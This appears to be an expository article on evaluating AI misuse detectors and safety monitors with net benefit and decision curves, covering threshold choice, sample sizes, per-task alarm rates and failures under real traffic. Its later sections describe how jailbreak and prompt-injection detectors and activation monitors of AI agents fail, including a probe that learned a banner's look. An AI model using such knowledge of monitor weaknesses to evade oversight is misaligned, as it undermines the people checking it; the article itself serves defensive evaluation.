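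A patient considering cancer surgery usually bears both the risk of an unnecessary operation and the risk of an untreated cancer, so their own preferences can settle the ratio between the two harms. In misuse detection, the users who are wrongly refused are mostly not the people whom a missed weapons request would endanger, so asking users how many refusals they would tolerate captures only one side's preferences. The company that sets the cut-off also has its own commercial interests. The ratio is therefore closer to a policy decision, and publishing it would let people on both sides challenge it.

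### Cases that matter more than others

Net benefit, like the expected loss, gives every miss the same weight. But Elkan (2001) points out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* that in many applications an error matters more on some examples than on others.

Averaging the harm of a miss works only if a detector catches serious cases about as often as minor ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful exchanges, missing any of 990 minor ones is as bad as 10 false alarms, and missing any of the 10 serious ones is as bad as 10,000. The average miss is then as bad as about 110 false alarms. At that ratio, both detectors do best at their middle cut-off, where B has the higher net benefit, 659 to A's 609. But if A catches nine of the 10 serious exchanges there and B catches five, weighting each exchange by its own severity gives a net benefit, measured in false alarms, of about 86,900 for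 A and 47,500 for B.

The threshold rule itself still works when $h$ and $b$ vary between cases. A system can estimate both for each case and act when the case's probability exceeds its own $h/(h+b)$. Severity is hard to estimate from a single prompt, so it is more practical to set a ratio and cut-off for each category of harm and calculate net benefit separately for each. In the example, a separate result for the serious exchanges would show B's weakness, although 10 cases are too few to measure it precisely.

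### Catastrophic harm

A single ratio is hardest to justify for a misuse that could kill thousands of people, because it can seem worse than any number of refused chemistry questions. If a miss were treated as infinitely bad, the threshold would be zero and the developer would have to refuse everything. A large enough finite ratio has the same effect. Below A's loosest cut-off, there are about 45,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so refusing all traffic has a higher net benefit than A once a miss is worse than about 45,000 false alarms.

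The ratio needn't be that high even if the catastrophe is extremely bad, because $b$ is the harm that one catch averts on average. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as a billion wrongful refusals, one in 100,000 harmful requests would lead to it if the model answered, and a refusal prevents half of those catastrophes. One catch is then worth 5,000 false alarms, which gives a threshold of about 0.02%. The developer must count each of these chances only once. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of the same double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the very outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent. If a detector's score is the chance that a request is harmful, the chance that a harmful request leads to a catastrophe should be counted only in $b$.

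Nobody can measure the chance that a harmful exchange would lead to the catastrophe. If it is one in 100,000, a catch is worth 5,000 false alarms, and A has the higher net benefit (960 against 830). If it is one in ten million, a catch is worth only 50 false alarms, and B has the higher net benefit (630 against 500). Both estimates are conceivable, and a larger test set wouldn't help us choose between them.

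Averaging over the possible values gives a definite answer, but an unlikely estimate can dominate it. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a catch is worth 50 false alarms and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is worth a million. The average is about 50,000, enough to favour refusing all traffic over using A. Almost all of that average comes from the estimate of a million, which has the least evidence behind it.

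Refusing everyone does more damage than the formula implies, because closing a service harms users more than the same number of separate refusals would. It also averts less harm, because some users would move to models with weaker safeguards. These effects weaken the case for refusing everything, but the case for a very low refusal threshold on the most dangerous topics remains strong.

The Brier score and log loss also weight the possible trade-offs between misses and false alarms by a formula, not by evidence about the harm. Flores and colleagues show that the Brier score averages expected loss evenly over $c$, the loss from a false alarm when the losses from the two errors add up to 1. Only 1% of its weight falls on cases where a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Log loss gives equal weight to each tenfold range of that ratio, so it is more sensitive to rare, high-consequence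 decisions, which may suit an evaluator who worries about disasters.

A developer can often do more by reducing $h$ than by arguing about $b$. Suppose an alarm starts a second check that rarely makes mistakes and does a hundredth as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If a catch is worth between 50 and 5,000 wrongful refusals, it is worth between 5,000 and 500,000 of these checks. A has a higher net benefit than B over that whole range, so people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 100 can still agree to use A as the first-stage detector. Near the top of the range, sending every exchange to the second check has an even higher net benefit, if the developer can afford it.

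## Decision curves and how to read them

Net benefit depends on the threshold probability, and people disagree about where the threshold should be. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so each reader can look up the value at their own threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* suggests thinking of the vertical axis as benefit and the horizontal axis as preference. The left side of the curve applies to people who mainly worry about missing a harmful case, and the right side to those who mainly worry about false alarms.

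### Drawing the curve for A and B

A decision curve plots a detector's net benefit across a range of thresholds. If the detector's scores are probabilities, the threshold is also the cut-off. Detectors A and B each have only three known cut-offs, so their curves use whichever one gives the highest net benefit at each threshold.

Suppose one catch is worth $r$ false alarms. Per million exchanges, A's net benefit is $400 - 999/r$ at its strictest cut-off, $700 - 9{,}990/r$ at the middle one and $980 - 99{,}900/r$ at the loosest. The middle cut-off becomes the best choice when $r$ reaches about 30, and the loosest becomes the best at about 321. B's best cut-off changes at about 90 and 899.

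The plot also needs lines for the two policies that use no detector. Never raising an alarm gives a flat line at zero, and raising one on every exchange gives $1{,}000 - 999{,}000/r$. The best policy at each threshold is the one whose line is highest of the four.

| Threshold probability | One catch is worth | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 39.4% | Less than 1.5 false alarms | No alarms |
| 1.1% to 39.4% | 1.5 to 90 | B at its strictest cut-off |
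| 0.26% to 1.1% | 90 to 391 | B at its middle cut-off |
| 0.0022% to 0.26% | 391 to 44,955 | A at its loosest cut-off |
| Below 0.0022% | More than 44,955 | An alarm on every exchange |

A and B swap ranks at the 0.26% threshold found earlier, where both have a net benefit of about 724. A is the best policy only at its loosest cut-off, where it raises 99,900 false alarms per million exchanges.

### When a detector is worse than no detector

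Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains the crossings with the default policies using two familiar quantities. A detector beats raising no alarms exactly when its precision is above the threshold probability. It beats an alarm on every case exactly when the share of harmful cases among those it leaves alone is below the threshold. The first rule follows from rewriting net benefit as

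$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{share of cases flagged}}{1-p_t}\,\bigl(\text{precision} - p_t\bigr).$$

At its middle cut-off, A has a precision of 6.5%, so with a 10% threshold the bracket is negative, and the formula gives the same loss of 410 per million that we got by counting errors in the last section. The second rule explains the lower end of B's useful range. Of the 899,250 exchanges B doesn't flag at its loosest cut-off, 150 (0.017%) are harmful. Someone with a threshold of 0.01% would want those exchanges flagged too, so for them B is worse than flagging everything.

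The two default policies, flagging everything and flagging nothing, are equally good when the threshold equals the base rate. Above that threshold the detector has to beat flagging nothing, and below it flagging everything. Hoessly uses this to explain why the direction of a calibration error matters. A detector that overstates risk flags too many harmless cases, which lowers its precision and can make it worse than flagging nothing at high thresholds. One that understates risk misses too many harmful cases and can be worse than flagging everything at low thresholds.

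The first failure is more likely for safety classifiers, because scores learned on balanced data overstate the risk and because almost any plausible threshold for refusing a request is above a base rate of 0.1%. The formula also shows that the damage grows with the share of traffic flagged.

Earlier work showed that a moderately calibrated model can't be expected to do worse than either default. Hoessly adds that moderate calibration is a stronger condition than necessary. A detector used at one threshold has to pass only the two tests above, and a developer can check both by labelling a random sample of flagged exchanges and another of unflagged ones.

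### Fixing the range of thresholds first

A detector rarely has the highest net benefit at every possible threshold, so the conclusion depends on which thresholds are relevant. The step-by-step guide tells investigators to choose a reasonable range based on the harms of false positives and false negatives before checking whether the model has the highest net benefit across that range. It calls using the curve to choose the threshold "a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding".

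*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* made a version of this mistake. It defined the reasonable range as the interval between the points where the model's curve crosses the curves of the two default policies. By that method, A's reasonable range would be 0.0022% to 28.6%, and A would be useful throughout it because the method selects exactly the thresholds at which A is useful. A much worse detector would also be useful throughout its own, narrower range.

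*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* handled this better by choosing in advance which thresholds to interpret. Its plot covers thresholds from 5% to 95%, but the chosen range was 5% to 30%, because an alarm there leads to expert review or a tissue test. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation at the 5% threshold and 2.3 times as bad at 30%.

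The choice of range can determine whether A or B wins. B is best throughout if a catch is worth 20 to 200 false alarms, while A is best throughout if a catch is worth 500 to 5,000. A researcher who had already seen the curves could defend either range and so recommend either detector. If the range agreed beforehand is 20 to 2,000, it includes the point where the curves cross. The guide's advice would then be to call neither detector better in general and to state which preferences favour each one.

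### A logarithmic axis for rare harm

Medical decision curves usually have a linear horizontal axis. That works in the guide's main example, where 10% of the men have high-grade prostate cancer and the plot stops at a threshold of 20%. It doesn't work when harm is rare, because the relevant thresholds are too close together to read. For A and B, on a 15-centimetre axis from 0 to 100%, every threshold at which A beats B would fit into the first 0.4 millimetres.

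A logarithmic axis solves this by giving each tenfold change in the threshold the same width. If it runs from 0.001% to 100%, the range where A is best takes up 41% of the width and the range where B is best takes up 44%. Labels such as "one catch is worth 100 false alarms" would make the axis easier to use than probabilities like 0.99%. The vertical axis should stop just below zero. At a threshold of 50%, flagging every exchange has a net benefit of −998,000 per million, and on a plot tall enough to show that, the two detectors' curves would look like a single flat line.

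Readers should also check which base rate the curve assumes. Often half the examples in a safety test set are harmful. On such a set, classifier A at its middle cut-off is better than raising no alarms for all thresholds up to 98.6%. In traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, it is better only for thresholds up to 6.5%. Case-control studies in medicine have the same problem, because researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to include. Rousson and Zumbrunn adapted decision curves to these studies.

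### Cost curves and averages over thresholds

Computer scientists developed a similar plot, the cost curve, which shows expected loss instead of net benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compared the two. The closest relative of the decision curve is the Brier curve, a cost curve that treats the scores as probabilities and uses the threshold as the cut-off. Its horizontal axis is the same, and its height converts directly:

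$$\text{net benefit} = \pi - \frac{\text{Brier loss}}{2(1-p_t)}.$$

At any single threshold, then, the same detector always does better on both plots. Millard and colleagues also borrow the upper envelope from cost curves. This line shows the net benefit a detector would have with the best cut-off at each threshold. The gap between it and the ordinary decision curve is the net benefit that better calibration could add without a new model. In their simulation, with 20% positive cases, the gap was large at thresholds from 10% to 60%. The curves for A and B above are upper envelopes, so they overstate net benefit if the developer can't find the best cut-off in practice.

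The two plots can disagree when someone averages over thresholds. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) explains why decision curves are meant to be read vertically, one threshold at a time. Net benefit fixes the value of a catch and lets the harm of a false alarm vary, though one could instead fix the harm and let the value vary. This choice doesn't affect which classifier does better at a single threshold, but it can change which one has the higher average across thresholds.

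Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a catch is worth 9 false alarms or 999.

| Unit | A at 9 | A at 999 | A's average | B at 9 | B at 999 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | 289 | 880 | 585 | 539 | 750 | 645 |
| False alarms | 2,601 | 879,120 | 440,861 | 4,851 | 749,250 | 377,051 |

B has the higher average net benefit when it is measured in catches, and A has the higher average when it is measured in false alarms. The right unit depends on which harm the developer is less sure about. For a misuse detector, the harm of a wrongful refusal is fairly well understood and the harm of a missed weapons request isn't, so false alarms are the better unit, and A has the higher average. Sometimes both harms vary, as in Millard and colleagues' example of prostate screening, where older men have fewer years of life to gain from a biopsy and a higher risk of complications.

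The Brier score is the area under the Brier curve, so it is also an average over thresholds. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that it covers every trade-off from 0 to 1, including many that no doctor would accept. Flores and colleagues accept the objection but keep the score, limiting the average to a plausible range from $a$ to $b$. Their bounded Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Bigl[\text{mean}\,\bigl(y-\text{clip}(s)\bigr)^2 - \text{mean}\,\bigl(y-\text{clip}(y)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

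where $s$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. The clip function raises anything below $a$ to $a$ and lowers anything above $b$ to $b$. With a range of 0.5% to 5%, scores of 60% and 99% both become 5%, because everyone with a threshold in the range would act on either. The second term removes the penalty that clipping would impose even on a perfect detector.

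Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison behind the 2017 objection and found that the bounded score ranked models similarly to net benefit at a 5% threshold. In their breast cancer data, the model with the best bounded score had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others).

When harm is rare, the weighting of thresholds needs another adjustment. If plausible thresholds run from 0.05% to 5%, an even average gives only 1% of the weight to those below 0.1%. The bounded log loss, which Flores and colleagues also derive, gives them about 15%, so it suits a developer whose estimates of the harm differ by factors of ten. Both measures need accurate probabilities, so a detector with uncorrected scores would do badly on them even if its developer had chosen an excellent cut-off.

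### AUROC as a ceiling

In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) compare AUROC with the area under the net benefit curve, calculating both on the same fixed set of thresholds. They show that the largest possible area rises with AUROC, but the smallest doesn't depend on it.

One of the paper's illustrations has equal numbers of positive and negative cases and thresholds at 0, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A perfect model would have an area of 0.5 under its decision curve. By the paper's formula, raising AUROC from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the highest attainable area from 0.355 to 0.435, while the lowest stays at −0.54. A model with an AUROC of 0.9 can therefore do far worse than raising no alarms, which has an area of zero. A large area, however, guarantees a certain minimum AUROC.

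The minimum area is low because a detector's probabilities can be wrong without affecting its AUROC. Chi and Birbil give a procedure that raises the area on the training data by moving groups of misplaced scores to the neighbouring threshold. It can keep the cases in their original order, so AUROC hardly changes. A developer can also avoid the worst outcomes by using labelled traffic to choose a good cut-off instead of trusting the stated probabilities. Even then, the detector with the higher AUROC needn't have the larger area. B has a larger area than A because A does better only at thresholds between 0.0022% and 0.26%, a tiny part of the range from 0 to 1.

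The ceiling is a good reason to reject detectors with a low AUROC early in development, but it helps little in choosing among the good ones, particularly when harm is rare. AUROC weights all thresholds evenly, so it hardly reflects the thresholds a developer would use.

### When reviewers can't read every alarm

Decision curves assume that acting on one case doesn't affect whether the system can act on the next. That holds for automatic refusals but not for human review, which is the most serious objection to using net benefit for monitors whose alarms go to people. For someone who thinks a catch is worth 999 false alarms, net benefit is highest for A at its loosest cut-off, which raises 100,880 alarms per million exchanges. A team that can read only 5,000 of them, in the order they arrive, would find about 49 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges.

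In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) calculate the "realized net benefit", the net benefit still achievable under a resource limit. Their main example is a model for admitting patients to intensive care in a hospital with only three beds available. The limit reduced the model's net benefit and changed the best way to allocate beds. They recommend doing the calculation before the model guides anyone's care, because a shortage of beds may remove most of the benefit.

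A limit on how many exchanges the team can read can also change which detector is better. Suppose the team can read only the 5,000 highest-scoring exchanges. If we join the points on each curve with straight lines, A finds about 516 harmful exchanges and B finds 687. If catching one harmful exchange is worth 999 false alarms, the limit reduces A's net benefit from 880 to 512 and B's from 750 to 683. This team should therefore use B, even though A has the higher net benefit on the decision curve.

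Singh and colleagues also consider a softer limit, where a hospital can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients. This recovers part of the lost benefit but makes each false positive more harmful. A monitoring team might similarly pay outside experts to read the overflow. If each false alarm the experts read costs ten times as much as one the team reads, extending A's review to its middle cut-off adds 184 catches and raises its net benefit from 512 to 640. The same step for B adds only 63 catches and raises its net benefit from 683 to 689.

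A fixed capacity makes one thing easier. If a team always reads exactly $K$ cases, every true alarm it gains replaces a false one, so net benefit per $N$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[TP - \frac{K-TP}{r}\right],$$

which increases with $TP$ for any value of $r$. The detector that places the most harmful cases in the top $K$ is therefore best, whatever a catch is worth. Flores and colleagues likewise show that net benefit at a fixed quota ranks models in the same order as precision or detection rate at that quota. The value of a catch still determines whether the team should fill its capacity at all.

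*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) includes an example that shows both effects. It compares two models that AI coding agents produced by improving a model that predicts flight delays. Their AUROCs were 0.7695 and 0.7471. The example then assumes a team that sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, where a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $100.

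| Positive cases found by | At 5,000 reviews a month | At 20,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with AUROC 0.7695 | 562 | 1,351 | 3,714 |
| Model with AUROC 0.7471 | 603 | 1,287 | 3,462 |

At the tightest capacity, the better ranker catches 41 fewer cases, which leaves the team about $4,500 a month worse off. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka present the figures as an illustration because they selected and scored both models on the same data and assumed that only the base rate differs between the test set and real use.

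Under Hoessly's first rule, the example is more damaging to AUROC than the table suggests, because the model with the higher AUROC does better only at review volumes this team should avoid. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, review is worthwhile only if more than one alarm in eleven (9.1%) is true. Both models exceed that threshold at 5,000 reviews, with precisions of 11.2% and 12.1%. At 20,000 reviews, precision is below 7% for both, and the team would do better to review nothing than to review that many.

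### Confidence intervals for net benefit

Every point on a decision curve is an estimate from a limited number of test cases, yet few published curves show confidence intervals. The step-by-step guide defends leaving them out with the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two bus routes, which have averaged 30 and 35 minutes. That person should take the faster route, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. *Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 article on confidence intervals by Vickers and colleagues, makes the general argument that someone forced to decide should choose the option with the highest expected utility, regardless of statistical significance.

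*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023), by contrast, argues that it may be better to collect more data before changing practice if net benefit is very uncertain or a new strategy has a high probability of being worse than the current one. Hoessly also advises showing uncertainty, for example with bands calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. They disagree with the guide less than it seems, because the guide accepts that intervals can help determine whether more research is needed. Unlike the traveller, who has to take a bus now, a developer can often run another test.

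Suppose A and B were each tested on a separate set of 100 harmful exchanges, and their false-positive rates are known exactly. At a 10% threshold, with both at their strictest cut-off, B leads by 250 net catches per million, with a 95% interval of about 116 to 384. At a 1% threshold, where both use the middle cut-off, B leads by 50, with an interval of about −74 to 174. A developer who had to choose today should pick B at either threshold. If the choice can wait, there is good reason to test more harmful exchanges at the 1% threshold, because the interval includes zero, but little reason to at 10%.

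Postponing has its own drawback, since the existing detector, or none, stays in use while the tests run. The intervals reflect only random variation in which test cases were drawn, so they would be just as narrow if every harmful exchange in the test set were an obvious request while real attackers disguised theirs.

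## Testing a cut-off before relying on it

Net benefit calculated on a test set holds in deployment only if the cut-off keeps the same detection rate and false-positive rate. Those rates may change even if every calculation is correct. The test may count single exchanges even though a false alarm disrupts a whole task, include too few harmless cases to establish a low false-positive rate, or use cases that don't resemble real traffic.

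### Alarms per exchange and alarms per task

A test set usually counts rows, such as exchanges or actions, whereas an alarm often stops or delays a whole task. Suppose a harmless task gives the detector $n$ chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability $p$. If the chances are independent, the probability that all of them pass quietly is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

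$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| False-positive rate per exchange | Harmless tasks with a false alarm, 10 exchanges each | 20 exchanges | 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the rate per task at 5% over ten exchanges, a developer would need a rate per exchange of about 0.5%.

A detector's chances to go off within one task are rarely independent. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit of monitors that read an AI agent's activations, Gao (2026) points out that with $n$ chances at a rate of $p$ each, the rate per task can then be anywhere from $p$ to $np$, capped at 1. For ten chances at 5%, the rate per task is 5% if the same few tasks set off the detector every time, and 50% if no task sets it off twice. Testing more rows doesn't narrow this range unless the developer also records which rows belong to the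 same task.

A more direct method is to take the most suspicious score in each harmless task and choose the cut-off from those scores. Both Gao and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* do this, and it requires no assumption of independence within a task. The detector also has several chances to flag a harmful task, so the detection rate per task is usually higher than the rate per exchange. Calculating net benefit requires the detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate to be in the same unit, preferably the one that an alarm affects.

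The right unit for measuring errors depends on what happens after a flag. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions. If errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would have at least one wrongful block. Anthropic says this would be a serious usability problem if each false alarm ended the session. Since a block normally leads only to a retry, the error rate per action reflects the harm better than the rate per session. The user is brought in only after several blocks. If errors were independent, wrongful blocks would almost never reach that number by chance, but errors probably cluster because an agent's second attempt often resembles the first.

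The choice of unit can greatly change a model's measured performance. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the software company Epic that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated predictions hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by stay makes the model look better because, for patients with sepsis, it uses only scores from the eight hours before onset and drops any earlier false alerts. The hourly results depend on how far ahead of sepsis an alert can come and still count as correct.

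### How many harmless cases a low limit needs

A developer who wants a false-positive rate of at most $a$ can set the cut-off at the highest score among $m$ harmless test cases. The danger is that these cases all happened to score low. If a cut-off has a true false-positive rate of $a$, the probability that none of $m$ independent harmless cases exceeds it is $(1-a)^m$. Keeping this probability to 5% or less requires

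$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-a)}.$$

Gao uses this rule to decide whether a test has enough cases to support any cut-off at all. With fewer cases than the rule requires, the test can't show with 95% confidence that a cut-off meets the limit, even if the cut-off is above every harmless score.

Conformal risk control, a method that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* applies to safety monitors, needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. It chooses the cut-off that raises the most alarms while satisfying

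$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times\text{observed false-positive rate} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le a,$$

where $n$ is the number of harmless calibration cases. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below $a$ on average, over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Even with no observed false alarms, $1/(n+1)$ must be at most $a$, which gives the minimum in the middle column below.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Minimum for an average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
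|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

A guarantee that holds only on average leaves considerable risk for a developer who sets a cut-off once. If the cut-off is the highest score among 19 harmless cases, there is a 38% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also tests a stricter version that limits this chance, and recommends it when errors have serious consequences and there is enough data.

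The minimum sample allows only a very strict cut-off. With 59 harmless cases, a cut-off at the highest score flags one in 60 new harmless cases on average, or 1.7%. The developer would have accepted 5%, so the classifier misses harmful cases that a looser cut-off would catch. With 372 cases, the developer can set the cut-off at the twelfth-highest score with the same confidence, which raises the average rate to 3.2%. These sample sizes assume independent cases, and a thousand exchanges generated from 20 templates may provide little more evidence than 20 independent ones.

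In experiments on maths problems and harmful conversations, both versions generally kept false alarms within their limits. How much harm they caught depended on the underlying scores. With a model fine-tuned to spot harmful text as it appears, the monitor caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset. With Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, it caught less than 80% in another. The same method can limit the miss rate instead, which a developer might prefer for the most dangerous requests, but then it doesn't limit false alarms.

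### When real traffic differs from the test

Both guarantees assume that real traffic comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond AUROC*, using detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. They set cut-offs to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four language models it monitored. Chance can't explain the gap, since a cut-off fitted on 200 prompts would rarely have a true flag rate above about 8% on prompts from the same distribution.

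An error this large can turn a positive net benefit negative. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve types and flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts are attacks and catching one is worth ten false alarms. At the intended 5% false-positive rate, the net benefit per 10,000 prompts would be equivalent to catching 47 attacks. At the actual rate it is −137, compared with 0 for using no detector.

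Tehabsim and colleagues found that resetting the cut-off on real users' prompts gave better control of false positives but revealed types of jailbreak that detectors mostly missed despite a high AUROC. They also found that changing the example prompts some detectors use for comparison could improve detection of one type of jailbreak and worsen detection of others. A developer who updates those examples therefore has to retest the detector as well as reset the cut-off.

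*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails based on text similarity, shows that even a very strict cut-off can fail. During calibration, the cut-off flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. Tightening the cut-off this far had also reduced detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to one.

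Guarantees from conformal risk control don't hold under such changes either. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) set cut-offs for an agent's tool calls on three groups of tools and tested them on a fourth. A single cut-off set by conformal risk control stayed within its limit in 12 of 24 conditions, while a fixed cut-off did so in 14.

When a cut-off fails on new data, the classifier often still ranks inputs well, and only the cut-off needs to change. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects hidden triggers in a language model from a drop in the acceptance rate. The normal rate differs between tasks, so a cut-off from one task fails on another. Even so, triggered prompts had a much lower average rate than normal ones on each of the four kinds of input tested. The paper recommends resetting the cut-off on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each task.

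When harm is rare, a developer can check the false-positive rate on real traffic with almost no labels. If 0.1% of exchanges are harmful and the detector flags 1.07% of all traffic, the false-positive rate must be between 0.97% and 1.07%, whatever the detection rate. This doesn't work for a false-positive limit of 0.05%, because harmful exchanges could account for all of the flags. Checking the detection rate is much harder because it requires labelled harmful cases that resemble those in real use.

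Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when it had had too little outside testing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, a cut-off within Epic's recommended range missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

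These figures imply that about one alert in eight was true. By Hoessly's two rules, the model beat both alerting on nobody and alerting on everybody only if finding one case was worth between about 7 and 17 false alerts. Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

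The second version ranks patients better, but a cut-off chosen at one hospital still can't be relied on at another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems that had each fine-tuned the model on their own patients. The cut-off needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. At that detection rate, precision was higher at a health system with an AUROC of 0.85 (26%) than at the one with the highest AUROC (20%), because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

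### The probe that detected a banner

A detector can also pass a test by recognising something that harmful test cases happen to share. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI agent in material the agent reads. The instructions appeared on a banner across a web page screenshot. The probe distinguished these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. A cut-off that caught 95% of attacks flagged only 0.5% of clean steps, so a test at a low false-positive rate would not have exposed the problem.

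Li and colleagues then changed the banner's text while keeping its position, font and colour, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't reliably distinguish the attack from gibberish, so its 0.5% false-positive rate is a poor guide to how often it would flag pages with similar but harmless banners. It didn't respond to every banner, though, and barely distinguished a harmless one with a different colour, length and style from a clean page (0.537). The probe seems to have learned mainly the look of the attack banners. Their meaning may still play some part, because the attack scored higher than the matching harmless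 instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. With only 20 test sessions and five harmless instructions, the study is too small to show how much.

The researchers found a simpler flaw in their tests of attacks hidden in text. Four basic features, including how much longer each prompt was than its clean counterpart, perfectly separated the attacks from clean prompts. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 for one kind of attack and 0.771 for the other. Adding an attack always made the prompt longer, so even a perfect score on this test would not have shown that a detector recognises malicious instructions.

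### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao examined whether monitors with a high AUROC can also work as alarms. The audit uses a "contract" with eight fields that define exactly what a result applies to. For AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's tool results, the fields were as follows.

| Field | What it specifies | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
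| Observability | What a monitor without activations may see | The visible history up to the planted instruction |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads its score | At the agent's first request after the planted instruction |
| Unit | What an alarm counts against | One security case, with ten attempts |
| Comparator | The rival monitor | Text features and forecasts from a larger model |
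| Calibration | How to set the cut-off | From the highest score of the safe attempts in each separate calibration case |
| Cost | Delay, review work and damage from intervening | Mostly not measured |

The other three settings were recognising high-stakes inputs, predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, and predicting whether a browser agent would fail its task. In each, Gao compared a monitor using text, one using activations and one combining both. The cut-offs had to keep false positives below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence.

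| Setting and monitor | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | Detection at the 5% limit | Detection at the 10% limit | Actual false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 0.7% and 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 2.4% and 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 0% and 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% and 0% |
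| Browser agent, activations | 23 | 0.874 | No cut-off | No cut-off | – |

Activations helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, adding them to the text monitor raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 37.8% to 64.2%, and detection of refusals from 61.3% to 71.9%. About a fifth of the refusal test requests had also appeared in training, but the results were similar without those requests.

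The 64.2% is partly due to the small sample. With 69 harmless inputs, only the highest score could serve as the cut-off for the 5% limit, and the actual false-positive rate was just 0.7%. Sample size matters less for refusals, where dropping the confidence margin raised the activation monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

On AgentDojo, the monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts and the detection rate over cases. Even so, the monitor raised no alarms at that limit, correct or false, so its net benefit was zero, the same as having no monitor.

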